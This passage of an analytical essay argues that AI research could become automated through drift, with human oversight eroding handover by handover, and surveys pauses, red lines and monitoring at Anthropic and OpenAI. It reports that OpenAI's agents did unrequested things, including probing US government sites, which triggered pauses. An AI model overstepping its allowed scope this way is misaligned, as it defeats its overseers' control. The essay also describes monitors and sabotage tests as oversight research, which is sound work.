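One reading of the case is that the written threshold worked. Without it, Anthropic could have kept describing its research as "significantly faster" indefinitely. Because the policy contained a number, METR could calculate that the company was close to it, Cotra could argue that the company had passed it, and Anthropic had to answer yes or no. Anthropic gave an answer it might have preferred to avoid, even though it had rewritten the policy less than a year earlier and could have done so again.

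Anthropic probably disclosed the determination partly because it was selling shares. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of its prospectus, but nobody can sue Anthropic for breaking its voluntary policy. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company put the news where the law gave it the strongest reason to be complete. A company with no shares to sell could have waited for its next risk report. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that most of what the public knows about the risks comes from those companies. The threshold also helped, because it gave the lawyers something definite to disclose, and an unspecified worry about fast progress would have been much easier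 to leave vague.

The other reading is that the threshold failed to serve its purpose, since people could date the crossing only afterwards and by argument. It may have happened by July 15, which METR finds plausible, or by early November, as Cotra thinks. If only present models count, it may not have happened at all, because Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 has met the threshold. November 10 is only the date Anthropic published its conclusion.

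Even with all the data, people would have to agree on a baseline. Suppose that hiring had raised the pace of progress from 1 to 1.3 before AI contributed much, and that the company kept this up for three generations of models. A present pace of 2 would then be only about one and a half times its fastest unaided pace, rather than twice. Since Anthropic attributed the speed-up of 2025 mostly to factors other than AI, the choice of baseline could determine the answer.

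Anthropic tried to deal with the delay by letting expectations count toward the threshold. It explained in its filing that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the new models is already finished. A rule that required observed proof would therefore always take effect late, while a forecast can in principle warn people in time.

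This makes the August assessment harder to defend. In July one of Anthropic's leading indicators already implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2, and the company believed that its models were helping to sustain the faster trend. Anthropic's best defence is that it thought its estimate was probably too high, and that the policy does not specify how confident an expectation must be or how far ahead it can extend. The wording is loose enough that reasonable people could have declared the threshold met in August or waited until the following year.

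Relying on forecasts also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. They can dispute published benchmark scores, but METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic removed from its assessment. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full material.

Both readings are largely right. The threshold led Anthropic to give a public answer, but the answer came too late, and too little of its basis was public, for outsiders to use the crossing as a chance to decide. Anthropic's decision in November was about how to describe its research, and the handovers that had sped that research up were already in place.

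### What the declaration changed

Under the policy, Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state at the threshold, in which it logs all critical work on its models and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans unusually ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour that include examining its internal workings. It wants its own staff to become better at getting round Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined.

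Anthropic had already set out these plans elsewhere in the policy and in a separate roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Most of the work would presumably have gone ahead without the declaration. The recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and Anthropic has not promised to meet them on its own. Under these recommendations, a developer should argue convincingly that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer should also analyze evidence about the models very carefully, because AI systems may by then have produced much of it and could have manipulated it.

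Other duties are firmer, but they depend on an awkward definition. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. The company has declared that it has met the threshold based on models it has not yet built, but it believes its newest released model has not crossed it. Read literally, the policy might therefore not yet require the review. Anthropic would find it hard to defend that reading in public, and METR had already reviewed two sections of the August report, so the duty may make little difference in practice.

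The promises to delay are a better test of whether the declaration has any practical effect. The first covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it can apply to a model that is only forecast. But it also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which Anthropic can scarcely have while OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. Unless one of these conditions holds, Anthropic can declare that it has met the threshold and continue training at the same pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on September 12 for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but the policy did not require Anthropic to do so.

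Two days after the declaration, Zinner reported only that Anthropic was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it had promised further reports. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

The company came closer to a decision about automation itself in the filing of November 2. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a story on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantive human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. Kaplan described a similar choice, whether to remove the last people from the process. Having no plans is weaker than a prohibition, and a rule would have to define "substantive" strictly enough that approval by an engineer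 who passes a thousand changes a day without reading them would not count.

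## How a large change can happen without a decision

Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design its successors alone, but people often end up in situations they never planned. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called one way this happens "drifting". Her essay *Big Decisions* (2006) contrasts drifting with "opting" and "converting", terms she had defined in *Opting* in the mid-1980s.

People opt when they knowingly make an irreversible choice that will change their core beliefs and values. Edward VIII opted when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved. People who drift also knowingly make decisions, but they never notice that any of them is big, and it becomes clear only afterwards that these small steps settled the course of their lives. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote that people can get locked into a career or a marriage without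 ever having definitely decided on it. People who opt keep thinking about the alternative they rejected and may measure their lives against it. Drifters presumably have no such alternative to look back on, because they never compared their options.

Taking small steps can also be a sensible strategy. Ullmann-Margalit describes an academic who is offered a post in a country they have never seen. They might teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, and only then decide. The academic can undo each step and knows which big decision the steps are meant to inform. An AI company does much the same if it lets agents run one team's experiments for a month, keeps the old procedure ready, and then compares the results. The trial turns into drift if the month ends, the agents stay, and nobody compares the results.

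Ullmann-Margalit wrote only about personal decisions and excluded those that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Her concept must therefore be extended somewhat to apply to a company. A person either notices that a decision is big or doesn't, but people in a company can differ in what they notice. The chief scientist may see where the handovers lead while the engineer making one of them is only trying to finish a job on time.

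The argument that AI research could become automated through drift has four premises:

1. People judge each handover on its own merits.
2. No handover is large enough to make anyone stop and decide about the whole.
3. Each handover changes the conditions under which people consider the next.
4. Going back gets more expensive as handovers accumulate.

If all four are true, AI research could become fully automated without anyone choosing it. This is a slippery-slope argument, so it needs evidence that each step leads to the next. It also doesn't show whether the result would be good or bad.

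### The self-torturer

One of OpenAI's teams stopped holding help sessions for researchers because attendance had fallen and OpenAI had other improvements for the team to work on. That was a good reason, and it's hard to see why anyone should have objected. Most of the handovers described so far had reasons like this. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes how a series of choices, each made for a good reason, can lead to a result that the person making them would pay to undo.

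A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he seems to have good reason to take the money. But at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be rid of the device.

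Suppose that living permanently with setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 12 × *n*² dollars. Moving from *n* to *n* + 1 then adds pain as bad for him as losing 12 × (2*n* + 1) dollars.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net position | Effect of one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$9,988 |
| 417 | $4,170,000 | $2,086,668 | +$2,083,332 | −$20 |
| 834 | $8,340,000 | $8,346,672 | −$6,672 | −$10,028 |
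| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $12,000,000 | −$2,000,000 | None |

He should stop at step 417, but going to step 418 makes him only $20 worse off, and nobody can put a value on a lifetime of pain to the nearest $20. At step 834, he would have been better off never starting. Even then, one more step increases his pain by only about 0.25%.

These numbers apply only if every step hurts a little, which Quinn denies. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that he can't consistently deny it. If setting 0 is painless and each setting feels exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 is painless too. They compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage don't change its display, but one must change it from 0 to 1. Similarly, the man might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting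 10 and 19% at setting 11, a difference he would be unlikely to notice from one week to the next.

Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that real people would often behave as Quinn describes. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide on another. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience, and the employer cares most about intelligence but ignores one-point differences in it. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third, because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first, because a two-point gap in intelligence is too large to ignore. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced circular preferences like these in experiments. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that a rational person who noticed the circle would revise some of these preferences.

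A manager who compares each handover only with the month before could make the same mistake, because the hours saved are obvious and the loss in how well people understand the work is too small to notice. Only someone who compared the laboratory today with the laboratory two years ago would have to weigh both.

Two other philosophers, Tenenbaum and Raffman, accept in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that each step is reasonable, but find fault with the series as a whole. They treat living a fairly painless life as a vague project, like writing a good book. No particular morning's work is essential to the book, but a writer who skips every morning won't finish it. In the same way, turning the dial every week is irrational even though no single turn is. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this argument can't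 succeed if vague projects merely give rise to the paradox of the heap, and that it fails for the self-torturer in any case.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, makes the more practical complaint that the man still doesn't know what to do this week. Most earlier writers, including Quinn, had advised him to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White objects that a man who went all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan would have broken none, yet he would clearly have gone wrong. Under White's own rule, the man may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. To apply it, he compares his position with all the earlier ones, not just the last. If he can't tell whether he prefers 301 to 300, he can look at every fiftieth setting and stop at the highest one he prefers to all those before it.

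This would be useful advice for an AI company, but White's rule applies only to people who knew enough at the start to make a plan. The self-torturer may try any setting before deciding whether to move, but a company cannot learn from a short trial what a laboratory without people would be like after a year. It can still compare its practices over longer intervals. OpenAI did this when it published figures on how its researchers used agents in January and in August 2026, which show a change that week-to-week comparisons would have hidden.

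The self-torturer also suffers all the pain himself, whereas an AI company gets most of the profit from a handover and shares the risk with the public. So even a company that followed White's rule perfectly might go further than the public would want.

The best objection to the second premise is that some handovers are plainly large. Letting agents start the main training run for a new model without anyone's approval would be a recognisable step, and senior people would probably discuss it. But a large step can look small by the time people take it. If engineers have approved the agents' last two hundred runs without changing anything, dropping the approval may seem like cutting paperwork.

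### From more code to fewer people to ask

A company's decisions change as it automates research, unlike the self-torturer's, which differ from week to week only in the pain he is already in. Each handover to AI creates new work, makes some old arrangements less useful and changes what the next handover would save.

Anthropic's engineers now merge code at eight times the 2024 rate, and someone has to check it. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need the whole working day to read eight times as much. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge.

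The reviewer was easy to approve because it catches bugs that some very good engineers missed, and it adds a check without removing one. But an engineer who knows the reviewer has already looked for faults has less reason to spend an hour reading a change, especially with many more waiting. If engineers do read less, the company can merge more code, which makes it harder to do without the reviewer.

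Anthropic has a similar problem with ideas. Its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more proposals, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Somebody has to choose among them, and the obvious way to save time is to have Claude sort them first. Anthropic hasn't reported doing so, but this would bring AI into the choice of research questions for the same reason it came into code review.

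At OpenAI, agents have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give researchers at help sessions. The company's main help channel also gets fewer questions, and as far as OpenAI knows, the missing ones did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers who would still rather ask a person therefore have fewer places to do so, and the people who used to answer get less practice and hear less about what is going wrong. Both effects make researchers a little more likely to take their next question to an agent.

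This sequence is a reconstruction from two companies, neither of which has reported all of it. Anthropic says that people couldn't keep up and that it introduced the reviewer, but it doesn't say that the first led to the second. It also hasn't published how long its engineers spend on each review, which would show whether human checking has become shallower.

The main objection to the third premise is that a company can respond to a bottleneck in more than one way. If its reviewers can't keep up, it could ask for less code, hire more reviewers, or have people read only the changes that affect how models are trained and monitored. It could also put the hours that agents save into supervision. Chan and colleagues list this among the ways automation might improve oversight, but they add that companies may use the time to make models more capable, which would create more to oversee. A company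 also has to choose the slower remedy again at each bottleneck, and people choose the faster one whenever they are in a hurry.

### What people get used to

A handover can also change the standard by which people judge the next one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and accepted the risk. Each later flight that came back safely with damaged rings seemed to confirm their judgement. By 1985 engineers were finding such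 damage on most flights.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that people mostly followed the rules, but that what they considered an acceptable result had shifted a little at a time. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

The same process could happen at AI companies. An engineer merges an agent's change after only skimming it, and nothing breaks. After a hundred such changes, skimming feels like the normal way to review code. This is partly reasonable, since a hundred successes are some evidence that the agent is reliable. But they are little evidence against a failure that happens once in ten thousand changes, and no evidence against one that appears only with a more capable model.

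The comparison has limits. NASA's engineers departed from a written expectation that the rings would suffer no damage. AI companies seldom had a rule about how closely a person must read an agent's work, so there may be no deviance to notice, only changing habits. Vaughan also chose a case that ended in disaster, and people rarely write books about the many times organisations relax standards that were stricter than necessary.

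The shuttle story also includes a decision. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The people at that meeting could have stopped the launch, but they judged the engineers' warning by standards shaped by more than four years of accepted damage. If AI companies do hold a meeting about the last human approval, the habits formed by then could affect their judgment in the same way.

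### What rivals do

One company's handover also changes the conditions for other companies. Suppose two companies each consider dropping human approval for their agents' experiments, and a company that drops it alone would get a month ahead. Each may reason that it should drop the approval, to get ahead if the rival keeps it and to avoid falling behind if the rival doesn't. If both drop it, neither gains a lead and both have less control than they wanted.

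This mechanism differs from the self-torturer's. Both companies know exactly what they're doing but lack a way to decide together. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for not promising to pause on its own.

The reasoning depends on how dangerous each company thinks the step is for itself. A company that believed dropping the approval would probably cause a disaster in its own laboratory would keep it whatever its rival did. Competition is therefore most likely to push companies into steps that look nearly harmless, so the argument again relies on the second premise. Competition also gives people a respectable reason not to look too closely at the danger.

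### The cost of going back

Unlike Quinn's man, who can never turn the dial down, an AI company can in principle return any task to people. The fourth premise is that doing so gets harder with time.

One reason is that people can lose skills when AI does the work. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22% in the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so some other change at the clinics may have caused the drop, but it came within months and among experienced specialists. At Anthropic, an employee described days on which everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark is weak evidence, but it's what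 one would expect from people who direct work they no longer do.

The amount of unfamiliar code also makes it harder to go back to doing the work by hand. At eight times the old pace, an engineer merges as much code in three months as they used to in two years. Anyone taking over that work by hand would first have to understand two years' worth of code, much of which no person wrote.

Companies may also train fewer people who could take the work back from AI. The Information reported that OpenAI was likely to have few internships for the young researchers queuing at its stand at a conference. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That preference is sensible for anyone with work to finish, but a field's senior researchers start out as interns, and a company that stops hiring interns may discover the shortage only five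 or ten years later.

An AI company, however, has advantages that a clinic lacks. It can keep every old model and every old version of its code, and its senior staff learned to do research before agents existed. People can also relearn skills, as those doctors presumably could. And a company could stop without going back to 2021, by keeping the agents it has and refusing the next handover. That would be much easier than reversing the last fifty. The fourth premise therefore supports the claim that companies won't reverse course better than the claim that they can't halt. But if rivals carry on, even halting would put a company at a disadvantage, whether or not its staff had lost skills.

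### The same argument about society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do all this work, institutions no longer need people and have less reason to look after them. People would still have votes and property, but may find these harder to use once their labour gives them no leverage. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies that don't depend on workers can press governments for rules that favour such companies.

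OpenAI's employees have already used such leverage. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. His return depended on the company needing its staff. Employees at a laboratory whose agents could carry on without them could still protest, but their resignations would matter far less. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous models to a handful of people with few checks on them.

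Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* point out that people would have AI systems on their side too. If those systems did what their users wanted, voters could ask them to explain what was happening, spot laws that harmed them and help organise resistance. People who own shares, or receive part of the proceeds from the state, might also keep considerable power without working. This is a good reply if most people have capable systems that do what they want, and if they notice the problem while votes and property still give them power. It's weaker if a few companies control the best systems. The paper's argument is much harder to test than the similar argument about laboratories, because the feared outcome is years away and involves every major institution at once.

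### A goal with dates

The most serious objection to calling this drift is that companies have publicly stated their goals. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in an October 2025 livestream that the company expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second.

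OpenAI has also put building an automated AI researcher ahead of other work. In an essay published the same day, Pachocki wrote that the company could probably make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but had given it lower priority because self-improvement and automated safety research were more urgent. An automated AI researcher is the first of three aims he lists for the company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects one too, and said in 2025 that it was "a few years away".

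By Ullmann-Margalit's definition, the leaders of these companies aren't drifting, because a drifter doesn't notice that the decisions are big. Pachocki fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences and writes that "we all need to make a conscious choice on how to proceed". OpenAI's engineers aren't stumbling into full automation while their managers ignore it. If the third and fourth premises are true, OpenAI may even be relying on them, as any organisation does when it expects early progress to make later progress easier.

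A company that sets out to build an automated researcher has also chosen the handovers that building one obviously requires. In the same way, someone who decides to drive from Paris to Rome has chosen to cross the Alps, even if they make no separate decision at each pass. So the reply that choosing an aim is not the same as choosing each handover is weak on its own.

OpenAI's chosen aim makes the reply stronger. The company wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and it defines the intern as a system that works under human direction. It says its reasons for automating research do not "necessarily" make rapid self-improvement an outcome to pursue. Fortune (2026) highlighted its admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there. Pachocki likewise thinks the core difficulty is keeping people part of the process, rather than building the automated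 researcher itself. So the company has deliberately chosen automation with people in charge. If reviewers skim more, help sessions close and approvals become a formality, it could still drift into March 2028 with the system it planned but without the supervision it planned, even though nobody chose to give that supervision up.

Pachocki's reason for pursuing the goal also raises a doubt about how free the choice was. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because this is the only way to stay at the frontier, and he gives the same reason for the company's turn to very large amounts of computing power around 2017. Such a reason favours the next step at every stage, as the $10,000 does for the self-torturer. Ullmann-Margalit speculated that people who struggle to face a big decision sometimes arrange things so that one option looks inevitable, much as converts feel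 that they have no choice. Pachocki doesn't quite do this, because he says that greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, may not be what researchers should collectively do. But OpenAI is still working towards something while hoping that everyone will agree to slow it down.

The other reply, that a company's choice is not the public's, is harder to answer, and OpenAI concedes the point. It writes that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices", and that it published its figures so people could take part in an informed debate. Publishing them removes one cause of drift, because readers can see that the steps add up to a large change, but it doesn't give them a vote. Pachocki writes that "we all" must choose, and he suggests safety standards that governments or outside auditors would enforce, and international coordination to slow development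 as needed, but OpenAI can't create either alone.

Defenders of the companies could answer that the public rarely votes on technologies, and that legislators who know about a company's plans and don't intervene have allowed them. This is partly right. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) recalls William James's point that some decisions are forced on us, because declining to make them has equally large consequences. Governments have been in that position at least since OpenAI announced its dates. But a legislator who has never considered the question hasn't made a choice by ignoring it, and neither have the many people who have never heard of the March 2028 date. For them, the automation of AI research would still be a drift, even if someone else had scheduled every step.

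## Where people can still choose: pauses, red lines and measurement

A company that has set dates for an automated researcher can still pause along the way. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, both times because it had found its agents doing things nobody had asked for, not because they were doing too much of the research. The first time, the agents had done these things in OpenAI's own systems and at Hugging Face, and the second time on the open internet.

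### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions of July and August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the second pause.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | The service that runs code during training | It came back with tighter limits, and teams had to rework their experiments to fit |
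| Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Some work resumed under new controls, but the largest planned run was still on hold on August 18 |
| From August 7 | Work on Astra models outside high-security environments | Teams moved the work over piece by piece, starting with safety research |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training resumed without live internet access |

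The August restrictions applied to Astra because early tests suggested it might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Outsiders may have learned of the September pause days after it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported on September 26 that the decision had come hours after a disclosure the day before, but OpenAI later said the pause began on September 20. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

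OpenAI also wrote down a rule for stopping. Automatic detectors check every token that a monitored model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The work therefore stops when people are unsure, whereas in most handovers it continues even if people can't tell whether they still understand it. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

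The pauses are good evidence that people at a leading company can still interrupt its most valuable work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that people could interrupt the automation of research, because each pause began with a specific incident. A gradual handover may never produce one, since no detector alerts the safety team when researchers start to read a little less of what their agents write.

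### Where the computers went

In the week after August 7, the number of chips that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, on top of an earlier drop. According to OpenAI, the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the compute "moved rather than stopped". Together, the percentages imply that for every 100 chips in use at the start of that week, the number used for Astra fell from roughly 25 to 10 after the new restrictions, while the number used for other models rose from 75 to 88. Total use fell by only about 2%.

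The restrictions may have slowed OpenAI's progress by more than 2%. Researchers may learn less from an hour of computing on a weaker model, and OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused great cost and delays. But many results on weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Researchers who ran experiments also ran more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had acquired many more computers in the meantime.

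OpenAI had restricted how it trained and tested its strongest models, but researchers did not hand fewer research tasks to agents. Their spending on agents rose steeply during those weeks.

Stopping one activity may not slow a company's research overall, because the computers it frees can be used for other research. OpenAI wanted to make its work on Astra secure, and moving that work into safer environments served this aim whatever the other chips were doing. A company that wanted to slow its research as a whole would have to restrict every activity that could replace the one it stopped, or decide what the freed computers may do. OpenAI writes that discussions about the pace of AI should include how best to use computing that falls under new controls. It had already done something similar between July 20 and August 6, when most of the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra went to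 runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

Companies and governments could agree on a red line in advance instead of waiting for an incident. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) define a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments. They asked 25 researchers about red lines in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

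The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, agreed to talk. They found seven of the 25 through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal connections and recommendations from earlier participants. People who had never given the subject much thought were probably less likely to be included.

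According to the study's summary, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a chart from the same study in which 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The counts may differ because of how the answers were sorted into categories, which Field and colleagues did with Claude when they made the charts. A majority was worried by either count, though two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, and others, mostly academics, thought it possible but were not much concerned.

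Most participants expected the change to be gradual. Seventeen described AI systems that first help with programming and then become more autonomous until they can make discoveries. A scientist at a frontier company objected to an "all or nothing view" of self-improvement, in which it isn't happening today but "one day somebody will try it and get it working". Self-improvement seemed "much more gradual" to this scientist.

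That makes a red line hard to place, and the participants were split on whether to have one. A forecaster at a non-profit said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people are worried about. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but the test could miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people worry about, but nobody knows how to measure it. Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for automated research, which it kept revising.

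Others doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One researcher at a frontier company expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A red line is also hard to define, because ordinary programming tools help improve the software that AI runs on.

Red lines are also hard to time, because a line can hold back useful work if it is drawn too early, or come too late to help. A scientist at a frontier company thought AI might reach a threshold such as automated research and it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", making a fixed limit look "pretty silly" in hindsight. There is some evidence for this view. In 2021, someone might well have drawn a red line at AI writing most of a company's code. Anthropic has since passed that point, and little changed on the day. A misplaced line does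 less harm if it requires a company to hold a review than if it requires a halt.

The best argument for red lines came from a former frontier company researcher, who called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines apply regardless of circumstances, which makes them crude but also means nobody can argue their way to an exception. This is valuable in a company where every handover has a good justification.

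Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more insight into how companies use models internally. With transparency, nobody has to choose the right limit beforehand, but it leaves open what anyone will do on learning that a company has automated, say, 70% of its research.

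### Declarations, laws and a request from the staff

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed a red line, which Field and colleagues quote as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This is simple enough to be a focal point in Schelling's sense, but its effect depends on what counts as "approval". Google's engineers chose the program that AlphaEvolve sped up and the test it had to pass, so the rule would have allowed Gemini's contribution to its own training. Read literally, it would also allow a laboratory where an engineer approves a thousand changes a day without reading them.

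Laws mention automated AI research without limiting it. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can comply with both laws and still automate as much of its research as it likes, provided it documents and manages the risks.

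Many duties also have triggers that are poorly suited to this purpose. *Comprehension Audits* observes that rules triggered by public release do not address the risks of automated AI research, which happens before release. A company could keep its best research model to itself for a year, and half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal. Other duties depend on how much computation a company used to train a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, relies on such thresholds. They roughly indicate a model's ability, but not whether people or AI did the research behind it.

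On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and Kaplan of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the statement. A few days later, Willison gave the number of signatures as 1,324.

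*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the statement by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The headcounts come from LinkedIn and include employees outside research. Still, most employees hadn't signed even at Anthropic, so the statement is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of the views of the companies' staff as a whole.

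People signed for different reasons. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training "and right now I kind of wish it was harder". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

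Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman had already talked with the White House about building such tools. The government's public response has been mixed at best. In September President Trump agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate safety efforts, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete proposals for pacing would come "soon".

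### Stopping alone and stopping together

The staff asked governments for help because they believed competition keeps any one company from slowing down. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, writing that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one. A single company could stop immediately, but Anthropic thought this would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

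According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped. They also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides whether those conditions are met. OpenAI chose the trigger, the end condition and the judge for its own pauses.

Suppose four companies agree to pause when AI completes half of the research tasks at any one of them with only high-level supervision. They will resume when the company's monitors catch 95 of 100 attempts by test agents told to sabotage an experiment. One company then counts 45% of its tasks as automated, but a rival using a different list of tasks puts the share at 55%. Without a judge whom both accept, the agreement breaks down as soon as the companies have to decide whether to pause. The judge would also need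 access to the task records, the monitors and the agents.

Checking compliance would be hard too. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses general-purpose equipment, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a success, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missiles being removed from service. But the experience and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. OpenAI's August figures suggest that inspectors of an AI pause would also have to know what the computers were computing. An inspector who could see only how busy the company's chips were would have noticed a change of about 2%, even though more than half of the work on Astra had stopped.

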